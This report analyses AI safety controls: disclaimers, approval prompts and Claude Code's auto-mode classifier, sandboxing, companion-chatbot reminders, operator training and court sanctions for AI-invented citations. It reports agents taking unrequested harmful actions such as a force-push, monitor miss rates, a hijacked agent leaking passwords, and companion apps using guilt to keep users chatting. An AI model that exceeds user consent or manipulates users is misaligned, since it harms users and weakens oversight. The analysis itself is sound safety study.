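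Ordinary code avoids this problem more reliably, which is one reason York advises that protective layers should not rely on the most advanced AI. In the firm's divided email system, invoices would still go only to the address on file even if both models misread the same message, because the code that enforces this rule doesn't interpret the message.

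## Warnings shown to users while they use AI

The ranking puts warnings below design partly because of its second premise, that controls requiring attention or memory fail more often than those that don't. On the road, automatic braking usually worked better than a collision warning alone, though not in heavy trucks. The closest comparison for AI is software that asks programmers to approve an agent's commands, where the built-in control outperforms the warning by a much wider margin.

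### Four steps from message to action

A runtime warning prevents harm only if the user notices it, understands it, believes it and acts on it in time. Some users drop out at each step, so the shares multiply:

effect = noticed × understood × believed × acted on in time

Each share is a fraction of the people who got through the previous step. The rates below are invented to show how the losses add up for a permanent notice at the foot of a page and for a rare message about a specific danger.

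| Step | Permanent notice | Rare, specific warning |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 30% | 95% |
| Understood | 90% | 80% |
| Believed | 60% | 80% |
| Acted on in time | 40% | 85% |
| All four steps | 6% | 52% |

Even a warning that gets 90 percent of people through each of the four steps works for only 66 percent of them (0.9⁴). Making the permanent notice twice as noticeable would double its effect, but only to 13 percent. The table's 52 percent for the specific warning assumes that the software always recognises the danger. If it recognises nine dangers in ten, the figure falls to 47 percent.

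Some warnings take more work to act on than others. An employee warned about a deletion only has to click "no", but a patient warned that a chatbot's answer may be wrong has to check it, find the mistake and drop the advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates scepticism, verification and reliance for this reason. A user can doubt an answer and never check it, or check it and miss the error. A user can also reject a wrong answer on a hunch, without checking it. Nearly all of the 18 studies reviewed in the paper measured reliance, but few measured scepticism, so when a warning fails, it is usually impossible to tell at which step.

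### Notices that a chatbot can be wrong

Many chatbots display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three cases, written so that either of two diagnoses was defensible. For each case, the student then saw an argument for the other diagnosis, presented as ChatGPT's, and could switch. Half the students saw the warning prominently displayed. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with the warning and 15.3 percent without it.

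The paper's title is slightly stronger than the trial can support. The estimate is so imprecise that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of switching. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people in similar experiments usually give an adviser, so there was little excessive trust for a warning to reduce. Neither diagnosis was wrong, so the trial measured how much students deferred to the chatbot but couldn't show whether the warning prevented mistakes.

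The notice did better in an experiment whose questions had right and wrong answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people to answer questions from a law-school admissions test and to estimate the number of objects in photographs. Participants answered once alone and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers had selected the advice so that about half of it was good and half bad. For some participants, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

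On the law-school questions, people who saw the reminder followed wrong advice that conflicted with their own answer 44 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people who didn't see it. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, 71 percent against 66, although that difference could easily be chance. A useful warning should reduce reliance on wrong advice in this way without making people reject good advice. Two other designs in the experiment highlighted low-confidence words in the model's answer or left its conclusion for readers to work out. Both made people better at resisting bad advice on these questions, but apparently also less willing to take good advice.

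The reminder did not improve people's use of advice on the estimation task, and it did not significantly raise final scores on either task. Each person saw it at most four times, and Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to become less effective as people learn to ignore it, so their result applies best to newcomers and occasional users.

Warnings about specific weaknesses seem more promising than general ones. Blanchard and colleagues point to a study in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. In another study, citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because sources make answers easier to check. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A hospital might therefore benefit more from a chatbot that links each dosage to its source page than from one that gives a general warning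 about mistakes.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested specific warnings in daily use. Its browser extension sends each chatbot answer to a second model, normally from another company, which checks for problems such as invented facts or flattery. A small coloured label under the answer shows the result, and the user can click it for an explanation. Forty-five frequent chatbot users ran the extension for two weeks, with the labels hidden in the first week and visible in the second.

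Nearly all the participants said they had become more aware of AI's possible harms, and of the warnings they rated, they called 67 percent helpful. Their estimates of how often chatbots are correct also fell slightly. But the researchers found no clear change in how participants used chatbots. Average scores fell on all five survey questions about habits such as checking sources. The two surveys asked about periods of different length, which may explain the drop, and there was no comparison group that never saw the warnings. Participants also earned a bonus for rating the warnings, so they had more reason than most people to notice them.

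The second model flagged a problem in 44 percent of answers during the second week, and over 90 percent of those problems were minor. In conversations about physical health, it flagged more than two-thirds of answers. A user who checked every flagged answer would save little time by using the chatbot. With so many warnings, alarm fatigue seems likely, as with factory sirens, though two weeks is too short to show it.

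### Disclaimers that disappeared

A notice may also fail to appear. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each, and counted how often the answers explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional. The share fell from 26.3 percent for the 2022 model to 0.97 percent for the 2025 models, two of which, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never said so.

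Sharma and colleagues did not count an answer as containing a disclaimer if it only advised seeing a doctor. They queried the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so they would have missed any permanent notice on a chatbot's web page. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its disclaimers were also poorly distributed, appearing in 81 percent of answers about mental health but 0.3 percent of answers about the safety of medicines.

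The decline matters for the ranking's first premise, that a built-in control stays in place. A notice on a web page stays until somebody edits the page, but a disclaimer that the model writes in its answer depends on its training, and a new version can drop it without anybody deciding that it should. Outsiders can't tell whether anybody decided to drop the disclaimers here. For medical images, the more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers, so some of the loss came where users needed the warning less. It is also unclear how much protection patients lost, since a general notice did little for Kıyak's students. Operators can keep the notice in place by putting it in the interface, but they should probably also make it more specific if they want it to work.

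### Approval prompts and the programmers who click them

Approval prompts look much stronger than notices. The software stops, shows the command and waits, so the user cannot miss the message and has time to read it. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, required approval by default before it changed files or ran most commands.

Users approved 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93 percent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Testing whether people read the prompts requires including a command they should refuse.

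Anthropic hired a research vendor to run a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester clicked. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The company gave the same commands to the classifier behind its "auto mode", a learned filter that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89 percent of them, and this rate did not change with session length.

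The comparison supports the premise about attention more strongly than any of the road studies, but the testers' low score probably exaggerates the problem. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and a programmer whose own database was at stake might read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since agents that don't stop to ask can work for longer. Even so, the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which ought to have made them more careful than usual, and the decline over the session is what fatigue would produce.

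The human check would also add little to the filter, according to the published counts. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6 percent of dangerous commands, barely more than the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The testers mostly caught commands that the classifier also caught, although human reviewers are often proposed as a second safeguard on the grounds that they make different mistakes from a model.

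Users also turn approval prompts off, for much the same reasons that some truck drivers switch off lane keeping. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. About 62 percent of users had either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions and users caught 13.6 percent of those they saw, prompts would stop at most about 10 percent of them (0.75 × 0.136).

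Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret because a model did the grading and the people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

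### Fewer prompts through sandboxing

Before auto mode, Anthropic tried to reduce the number of prompts by limiting what the agent could reach. The sandbox described in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) lets Claude Code change files only in chosen folders and connect only to approved servers. The user gets a prompt only when Claude Code tries to go beyond those limits. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut prompts by 84 percent.

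At that rate, a session that used to produce 50 prompts would produce eight. If the testers' results carried over, users would refuse perhaps 17 percent of dangerous commands instead of 5, which is still poor. People might read more carefully when every prompt means that the agent wants to leave the sandbox, but Anthropic did not report testing this. Most of the safety gain comes from the sandbox itself, which keeps a hijacked agent from sending out passwords even if the user would have approved it.

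The sandbox and the prompt also make up for each other's weaknesses. If a sandbox allows no exceptions, the operator is tempted to widen it for everybody, as with any narrow permission. A prompt for the occasional exception lets the limits stay narrow. But if the work needs exceptions all day, users are back to answering frequent prompts. Anthropic also calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

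### Reminders on companion chatbots

Lawmakers worry that people who use chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support may become dependent or be drawn further into a crisis, so several states require reminders. New York's law, in effect since 5 November 2025, requires companies to tell users of an AI companion that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar disclosure wherever a reasonable person might be misled. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

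Sixteen states had passed some kind of chatbot law by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature. The commission sees no useful policy distinction between products sold as companions and general chatbots that people use for company. A rule that covered only companion products would miss many of the people it was meant for. California's break reminder would also miss some users, since it appears every three hours and a teenager who chats for two hours every evening would never see it.

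A reminder that a chatbot is not human also differs from the other warnings here because most of its audience already knows this. In a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public-health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that this makes it a weak remedy. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know they aren't talking to a human and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder could therefore pass the first three steps and still have no effect, because the attachment doesn't come from mistaking the chatbot for a human.

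Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders could do harm. A lonely person who feels supported by a chatbot may feel lonelier if reminded during a painful conversation that they aren't talking to a person. They fear that, in the worst case, a reminder might encourage thoughts of dying to join the chatbot, a wish one young person expressed in a final message before suicide. They think reminders would be less risky in calmer conversations and want researchers to find out when companies should pause the reminders.

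This argument rests on studies of attachment and on individual cases, not on a trial comparing users who got reminders with users who didn't. It shows that harm is plausible but not how common it would be. There is also a case for reminders. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which daily chats with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health. However, participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. If reminders made chatbots seem less human-like, they might weaken those effects, though a user can know that a chatbot is software without feeling that it is. Reminders also benefit any user who believes that a person is typing.

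Break prompts concern the length of the conversation, not what the user believes, so the objection about ignorance doesn't apply to them. There is little direct evidence on whether they work in chatbots. Greene-Sanders (2026), writing for the US Congressional Research Service, lists them among the options for Congress but notes that most evidence on how people interact with chatbots comes from short studies or from the companies. The precedent from social media is discouraging. According to internal TikTok documents that NPR reported on in 2024, the app's 60-minute prompt reduced teenagers' use by about a minute and a half a day, from 108.5 minutes to 107.

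The rest of the product may also work against a break prompt. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit in which five of six major companion apps responded to a user's goodbye with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty. These tactics kept people chatting for longer. A prompt to stop is unlikely to do much if the chatbot then pressures the user to stay. Legislators could achieve more by banning these tactics, because that would change the design and would not depend on the user's response.

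California legislators have considered a stronger measure than reminders, "crisis interruption pauses" for companion chatbots, in a bill analysed in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026). A pause that the user cannot skip is a hard stop, so it would work on people who ignore reminders. It would also cut off someone in distress from what may be their only source of comfort, a stronger form of the danger Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe. The effect on that person would depend heavily on what they found in place of the chatbot.

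### Why browser warnings did better

Web browsers provide the best evidence that people will heed a warning on a screen. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to real users. Users clicked through only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's, although many security specialists at the time believed that people clicked through nearly every warning.

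Certificate warnings, which appear when a site cannot properly prove its identity, did worse. Users clicked through 33 percent of them in Firefox and 70 percent in Chrome. Users had some reason to take these warnings less seriously, because they were often false alarms caused by a site owner's carelessness, whereas warnings about malicious sites came from lists of sites already identified as dangerous. The gap between the browsers is harder to explain, because Firefox required more clicks to proceed but could also remember a user's decision, so people saw fewer repeat warnings for sites they had already accepted.

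Felt and colleagues at Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, making the safe choice a bright button and moving the option to proceed behind a link to advanced options. *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) reports that the share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points. The team had also hoped to improve users' understanding of the danger, but acknowledged that it had failed. A good layout can evidently make up for a weak second step, since a user who doesn't understand the explanation can still press the obvious button. For some sites, browsers have gone further and removed the option to continue.

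People are also more likely to heed a warning that interrupts them. In a 2008 laboratory study by Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong, 79 percent of people heeded warnings that blocked a fraudulent page, while only one participant heeded a warning that did not block the page.

| Warning | Appears only when danger is likely? | Interrupts the user? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser warning about a malicious site | Yes | Yes | Users turned back about 75–90% of the time |
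| Chrome's certificate warning, 2013 | Often a false alarm | Yes | Users turned back 30% of the time |
| Claude Code approval prompt | No, mostly routine commands | Yes | Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| *Safety Nudges* labels | Partly; 44% of answers flagged | No | More awareness, no clear change in behaviour |
| "ChatGPT can make mistakes" | No, always present | No | No measurable effect on medical students |

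The results aren't strictly comparable, because a browser user who turns back from a safe site counts as a success in the first two rows, while the testers faced a command that was certainly dangerous. But they suggest that interruption alone does little. Approval prompts interrupt every time and name the exact command, yet people approve most of the dangerous ones. The browser's malicious-site warning also has a record of usually being right. By contrast, a programmer who has approved 200 harmless commands has correctly learned that the next one will almost certainly be harmless too.

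Operators therefore need to make approval prompts rare by showing them only for commands identified as risky, which usually takes a rule or a learned filter. Showing prompts for a random one in 50 commands would also make them rare, but it would give users no more reason to read them. The warnings that work best on people are thus partly structural limits, because software does most of the monitoring and a person decides the few remaining cases.

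### Decisions that only the user can make

Claude Code's users rejected only 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval. Some of those plan rejections must have been about taste and not safety, but the figure shows that the same users do read and object when they can answer the question. A plan comes once, before the work starts, and the user knows better than anyone what the work is for. A permission prompt may require a tired programmer to judge a line of code that a classifier can judge better.

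The classifier's mistakes show when the user should be asked. Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user, for example, had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to shared code. The classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the code's recorded history, although the user had not mentioned one. A short question would settle what the user meant, which the classifier could not do by getting better at judging commands.

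A warning is the better choice when the user has information the system cannot get and has time to use it. This can be true of the company with the shared drive. Its agent can detect that nobody has opened a folder for six years, but not that the company's lawyers need it for a dispute that began last week. A ban on deletion would protect the folder but defeat the purpose of the clean-up. Asking the employee could protect the folder and let the rest of the work continue, if the employee knows about the dispute.

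Software can give people more time to respond to a warning than the road does. A driver who hears a collision warning has a second or two, but an AI agent's file deletion can wait a few days. The company uses that time better by showing one list of folders, with their owners and the dates they were last opened, than by asking about each of 200 files as the agent reaches it. The list lets employees use what they know about the folders. It is also easier to get to the right person, since the software can send each owner only their own folders.

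Some programmers already approve an agent's actions themselves only for certain tasks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all coding but approves each action when the agent reviews colleagues' code on Kai's behalf. Anthropic also recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems. Testers caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven, which gives some reason to doubt that advice. Manual review makes more sense for a few decisions a week, made by someone who owns the system and expects trouble, than for a prompt that appears all day.

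When users have no special knowledge, telling them to check the AI's answers mainly shifts responsibility to them. An airline's customer can't be expected to know the refund policy better than the airline does, so a notice on its chatbot to check important information leaves the customer to do the company's work. Courts may not accept this shift. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer, which the airline could have fixed, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

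## Training and conduct rules for operators

An airline can train and discipline its staff but not its customers, so training and conduct rules should work better inside an organisation than among the public. The road safety ranking still puts them last, and usually groups them together although they work in different ways.

Suppose the company with the shared drive worries that its agent will delete something important. It can train staff to recognise a bad plan, forbid them to let the agent work on the only copy of a file, or enforce that rule by checking the agent's logs every week and disciplining anyone who broke it. Training helps only if an employee spots the problem when it arises, perhaps months later. The rule takes less skill to follow, since the employee only has to know whether a backup exists, but people can forget or ignore it. Enforcement gives them a reason to comply as long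 as they expect somebody to check. The difference between training and rules mattered on the road, where driver education did not measurably reduce crashes but seat-belt laws reduced deaths.

### Doctors trained to use AI

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors saw the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

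Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and those given faulty advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The leading diagnosis was right 90.5 percent of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with faulty advice. The advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted it. The faulty advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if the doctors did as well as usual on the other three, they lost about 28 points on each case with an error.

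Twenty hours of training evidently did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. But everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial could not show how much the training helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. To find out, researchers would have to give faulty advice to untrained doctors as well.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan, also does not measure the effect of training, because both groups were trained. Doctors who could consult a language model scored 71.4 percent, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 percent. The paper concludes that doctors critically need AI education, but this difference shows the value of access to the model. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they must have missed or rejected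 a good deal of correct advice. A course that taught doctors only to be suspicious of the model could lead them to reject even more.

Many courses would tell doctors to check the model's sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggests that doctors who follow this rule can end up more confident in a mistake. With a model's help, 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Doctors who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time when it came with a source that supported it, compared with 34 percent without one. But doctors resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time when it came with such a source, compared with 92 percent without one. The comparison was not randomised, and wrong answers with convincing sources may be harder to recognise. Still, the result complicates the finding in Blanchard and colleagues'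 review that citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers.

### Phishing training at a large hospital

Security training has a much longer record than training for AI operators. Employers have spent two decades teaching staff to recognise phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Recognising these emails resembles supervising an AI system, because an employee has to notice a rare bad item among many ordinary ones while busy with something else.

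*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month trial at UC San Diego Health. The hospital system randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent them fake phishing emails about once a month. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page. In the fifth, they saw only an error message. Each of the four training groups got a different kind of page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about the email the person had just fallen for.

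Trained employees clicked on phishing emails an average of 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained employees. The choice of email made a much larger difference, with 1.8 percent of recipients clicking on a message about a suspended email account and 30.8 percent on one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56 percent of staff had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth.

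The hospital also required everyone to take an annual security course. People who had finished it in the past month did no better than people who had last taken it more than a year earlier. The study had no group that had never taken the course, so this comparison can't rule out a lasting benefit. But it counts against a benefit that fades over a few months, which Ho and colleagues had expected from earlier research on quiz scores.

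Low reach explains part of the result. Only people who clicked received the training page, typically about a tenth of staff in any campaign. More than half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed 24 percent of them. Repeat visitors completed the training about as often as first-time visitors, so fatigue was probably not the reason for the low completion rate. In earlier laboratory studies, volunteers spent up to 15 minutes on the material, which may be why those studies found larger benefits.

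People who completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click later than people who were shown one but didn't finish it. Those who finished may have been more conscientious to begin with, though completing a static page brought no such benefit. Only about a fifth of interactive sessions were completed, so even if the lesson caused the whole difference, it would have reduced clicking by only about 4 percent (0.20 × 0.19). The training groups as a whole were 9.5 percent less likely to click than the untrained group, so much of the benefit probably came from people learning that they had been fooled rather than from the lesson.

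A 2024 study by Daniele Lain and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues cite, supports this explanation. Employees who received training did no better than employees who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. The San Diego hospital, by contrast, had assured staff that their results would not affect their employment. Its trial therefore tested education without enforcement, and the small effect is weak evidence of what penalties would do.

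Ho and colleagues suspect that an organisation with limited money would do better to spend it on technical measures. For instance, a password manager can fill in a password only on the genuine site, so a fake site doesn't receive it even if the employee fails to notice anything wrong. They did not test this measure, and it would stop only some attacks, since an employee could still type the password by hand or open a harmful attachment.

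The comparison with AI is imperfect because phishing emails are meant to deceive, while most of a model's errors are accidents. The trial also covered only one organisation and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. But it had a control group who received no training page, which the trials of doctors trained in AI lacked. An operator that wants to know whether its AI course works could copy this design by delaying the course for a random half of its staff and planting a few bad outputs in everyone's work.

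### Rules and penalties for invented citations

Legal practice has the clearest example of a rule that predates AI, applies to its use and carries penalties. Language models sometimes invent court decisions or attribute made-up quotations to real ones, and some lawyers have included these in court filings.

Professional bodies have told lawyers what to do when using AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its governing body approved on 31 October 2026, include a guideline on diligence and verifying AI-assisted work. The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on generative AI. Courts have written rules too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an amendment to one state's court rules that requires verification that the authorities cited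 in filings exist and that the citations are accurate.

The penalties vary widely. In *Mata v. Avianca*, one of the earliest cases, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in 2023. Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company, describes a June 2026 case in which a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended one case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* reports that a Los Angeles judge chose a sum one cent below the level that would have required a notice to the state bar.

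Some judges combine penalties with education. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. The course makes sense if the lawyer didn't know that models invent cases, but less sense if the lawyer knew and didn't check.

The Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* shows that someone who knows the rules for using AI may still not follow them. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer who signed a brief containing invented quotations chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and led internal AI training. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. The lawyer used an AI search tool to draft and condense arguments, gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal,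 and filed the brief without personally verifying it. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but saw no point in another ethics course because the lawyer had already taken several.

Ignorance doesn't explain this failure, since the lawyer had both the knowledge and the rule. Verification failed because the lawyer was busy and relied on colleagues to do it. Such failures are predictable if attention is unreliable, as the ranking assumes. However, one case can't show how well training works on average.

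Enforcement also usually comes after the harm. Brinsa describes a Justice Department lawyer who broke department policy by uploading confidential documents to a public AI platform, including two that a court had ordered protected. The department detected the first upload and later referred the lawyer for possible discipline. Discipline may deter others, but it doesn't retrieve the documents. Software that blocked uploads to the platform would have acted before the disclosure.

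### What a rising count can show

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It listed 206 cases in July 2025, according to NPR (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill. Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 were in the United States. The total grew more than tenfold in about 15 months, while courts issued fines and professional bodies issued guidance.

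It would be easy to conclude that rules and penalties don't work, but three quantities determine the count:

listed cases = AI-assisted filings × share containing invented material × share that a court notices and writes about

Rules and penalties aim to make lawyers more careful, but the database does not measure how careful they are. Vaquill counted 207 entries involving American lawyers for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October, which is about 2.2 times as many per day. If lawyers used AI in twice as many filings, and the share of errors that courts caught rose by a tenth, the count would rise that much (2 × 1.1) without any lawyer becoming more careless. If use had tripled instead, the same rise would mean that lawyers had become more careful.

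People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries in the database, and lawyers for 587. Bar guidance and law firms' training don't reach people who represent themselves, so the worldwide total is a poor test of either. Not every entry is a penalty, and Charlotin includes some decisions in which a court discussed alleged AI use without confirming it. He also warns that the database does not track all fake citations.

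The count does establish that penalties have not stopped the practice. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a payment above one dollar. The median payment was $3,000, which is small for many law firms. Damage to a lawyer's reputation may deter more. Charlotin told AFP that a lawyer caught this way loses all credibility, though some still win the case on the merits.

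Several courts have also said they would have imposed lighter penalties on lawyers who admitted the error promptly. That encourages honesty and gets false material out of the record sooner, but it also weakens the incentive to check beforehand, because the penalty depends partly on conduct after the mistake.

The police-reported crash studies could divide crashes by the number of insured vehicles, but the database has no such denominator. Learning whether lawyers are becoming more careful would require drawing a random sample of filings each year, checking every citation in them, and finding out which lawyers had used AI.

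### Checking citations automatically

A citation is easier to check than most AI output because it refers to a document that either exists or doesn't. Software can pull each citation out of a brief, look it up in a database of decisions, and compare any quotation with the original text. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) notes that Charlotin offers one such tool, Pelaikan, which checks references before a lawyer files.

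Checking whether a decision supports the lawyer's argument is harder and requires reading and judgement. The cases cited in the Delaware brief were real, so software that checked only whether they existed would have passed it. Comparing the quotations with the decisions would have exposed the invented ones. But the lawyer's first correction removed the quotation marks and left the false descriptions in place, so it would have passed both checks.

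| Error | Look up the case | Compare the quotation | Read the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Catches it | Catches it, if the brief quotes the case | Catches it |
| The case is real but the quotation is invented | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| The case is real but the brief misdescribes it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it, if the reader is careful |

Ordinary code can do most of the first two checks. A lawyer could do the last one, or a trained model could attempt it, though it would make some errors, as any learned filter does. Automatic checking would leave lawyers with fewer and better questions, much as a sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts.

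Lawyers still need to check answers from research tools that retrieve real documents and write from them. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found that such tools invented material 17 to 33 percent of the time. At the lower rate, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have about an 84 percent chance of getting at least one answer with invented material (1 − 0.83¹⁰), if the errors are independent. Newer tools may do better, but lawyers would still need to check their answers.

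A firm's checker that only highlights doubtful citations is a runtime warning, though it appears rarely and flags a specific problem, like the browser warnings people heed. A court could impose a hard stop instead by having its electronic filing system reject any document that cites a case the system can't find. This would also cover people without lawyers, whom professional training never reaches. The system would wrongly reject some genuine citations, such as very recent or unpublished decisions, so the court would need a way to admit them. If filers could override a rejection themselves with one click, the hard stop would become a warning.

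### AI literacy and deployers' duties in EU law

The EU AI Act contains both an education duty and conduct rules for deployers, its term for operators. The education duty, in Article 4, concerns AI literacy and has applied since 2 February 2025 to providers and deployers of AI systems in general, not only high-risk ones. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of their opportunities, risks and possible harms.

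The original article required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, according to the new version as quoted by 9am.works, a site for freelancers. They no longer have to aim for a sufficient level. An employer could probably cite a course as evidence of such a measure, whether or not the course changed what anyone did.

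Article 26 sets conduct rules for deployers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. As adopted in 2024, it requires them to:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- give human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that input data under their control is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose;
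- monitor the system, and suspend its use and report it if it may pose a serious risk;
- keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them at work.

Overseers need the authority to reverse bad decisions, because spotting them isn't enough to protect anyone. However, the doctors in Qazi's study had training and were completely free to reject the model's advice, and the faulty advice still misled them. An employer could follow the wording of the oversight rule and get much the same result. Automatic logs, by contrast, don't depend on the overseer's attention, and they let someone else find out later what went wrong.

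As the Act stood in 2024, it set fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for companies that break Article 26. It named no fine for breaking Article 4 and left those penalties to the member states.

For now, only the education duty applies. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus postponed deployers' duties under Article 26 and providers' design duties under Article 9 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Stand-alone systems already on the market by the 2027 date will face the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A deployer could therefore use an older recruitment system for years without falling under Article 26.

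### The case for rules

An organisation can issue a rule in a day, much faster than it can build or buy a technical limit. Legislation also takes longer, as Article 26 demonstrates, partly because it depends on technical detail that has to be worked out first. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards that high-risk systems need. They published one in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. An employer can tell its staff to keep backups without waiting for the legislation or the standards.

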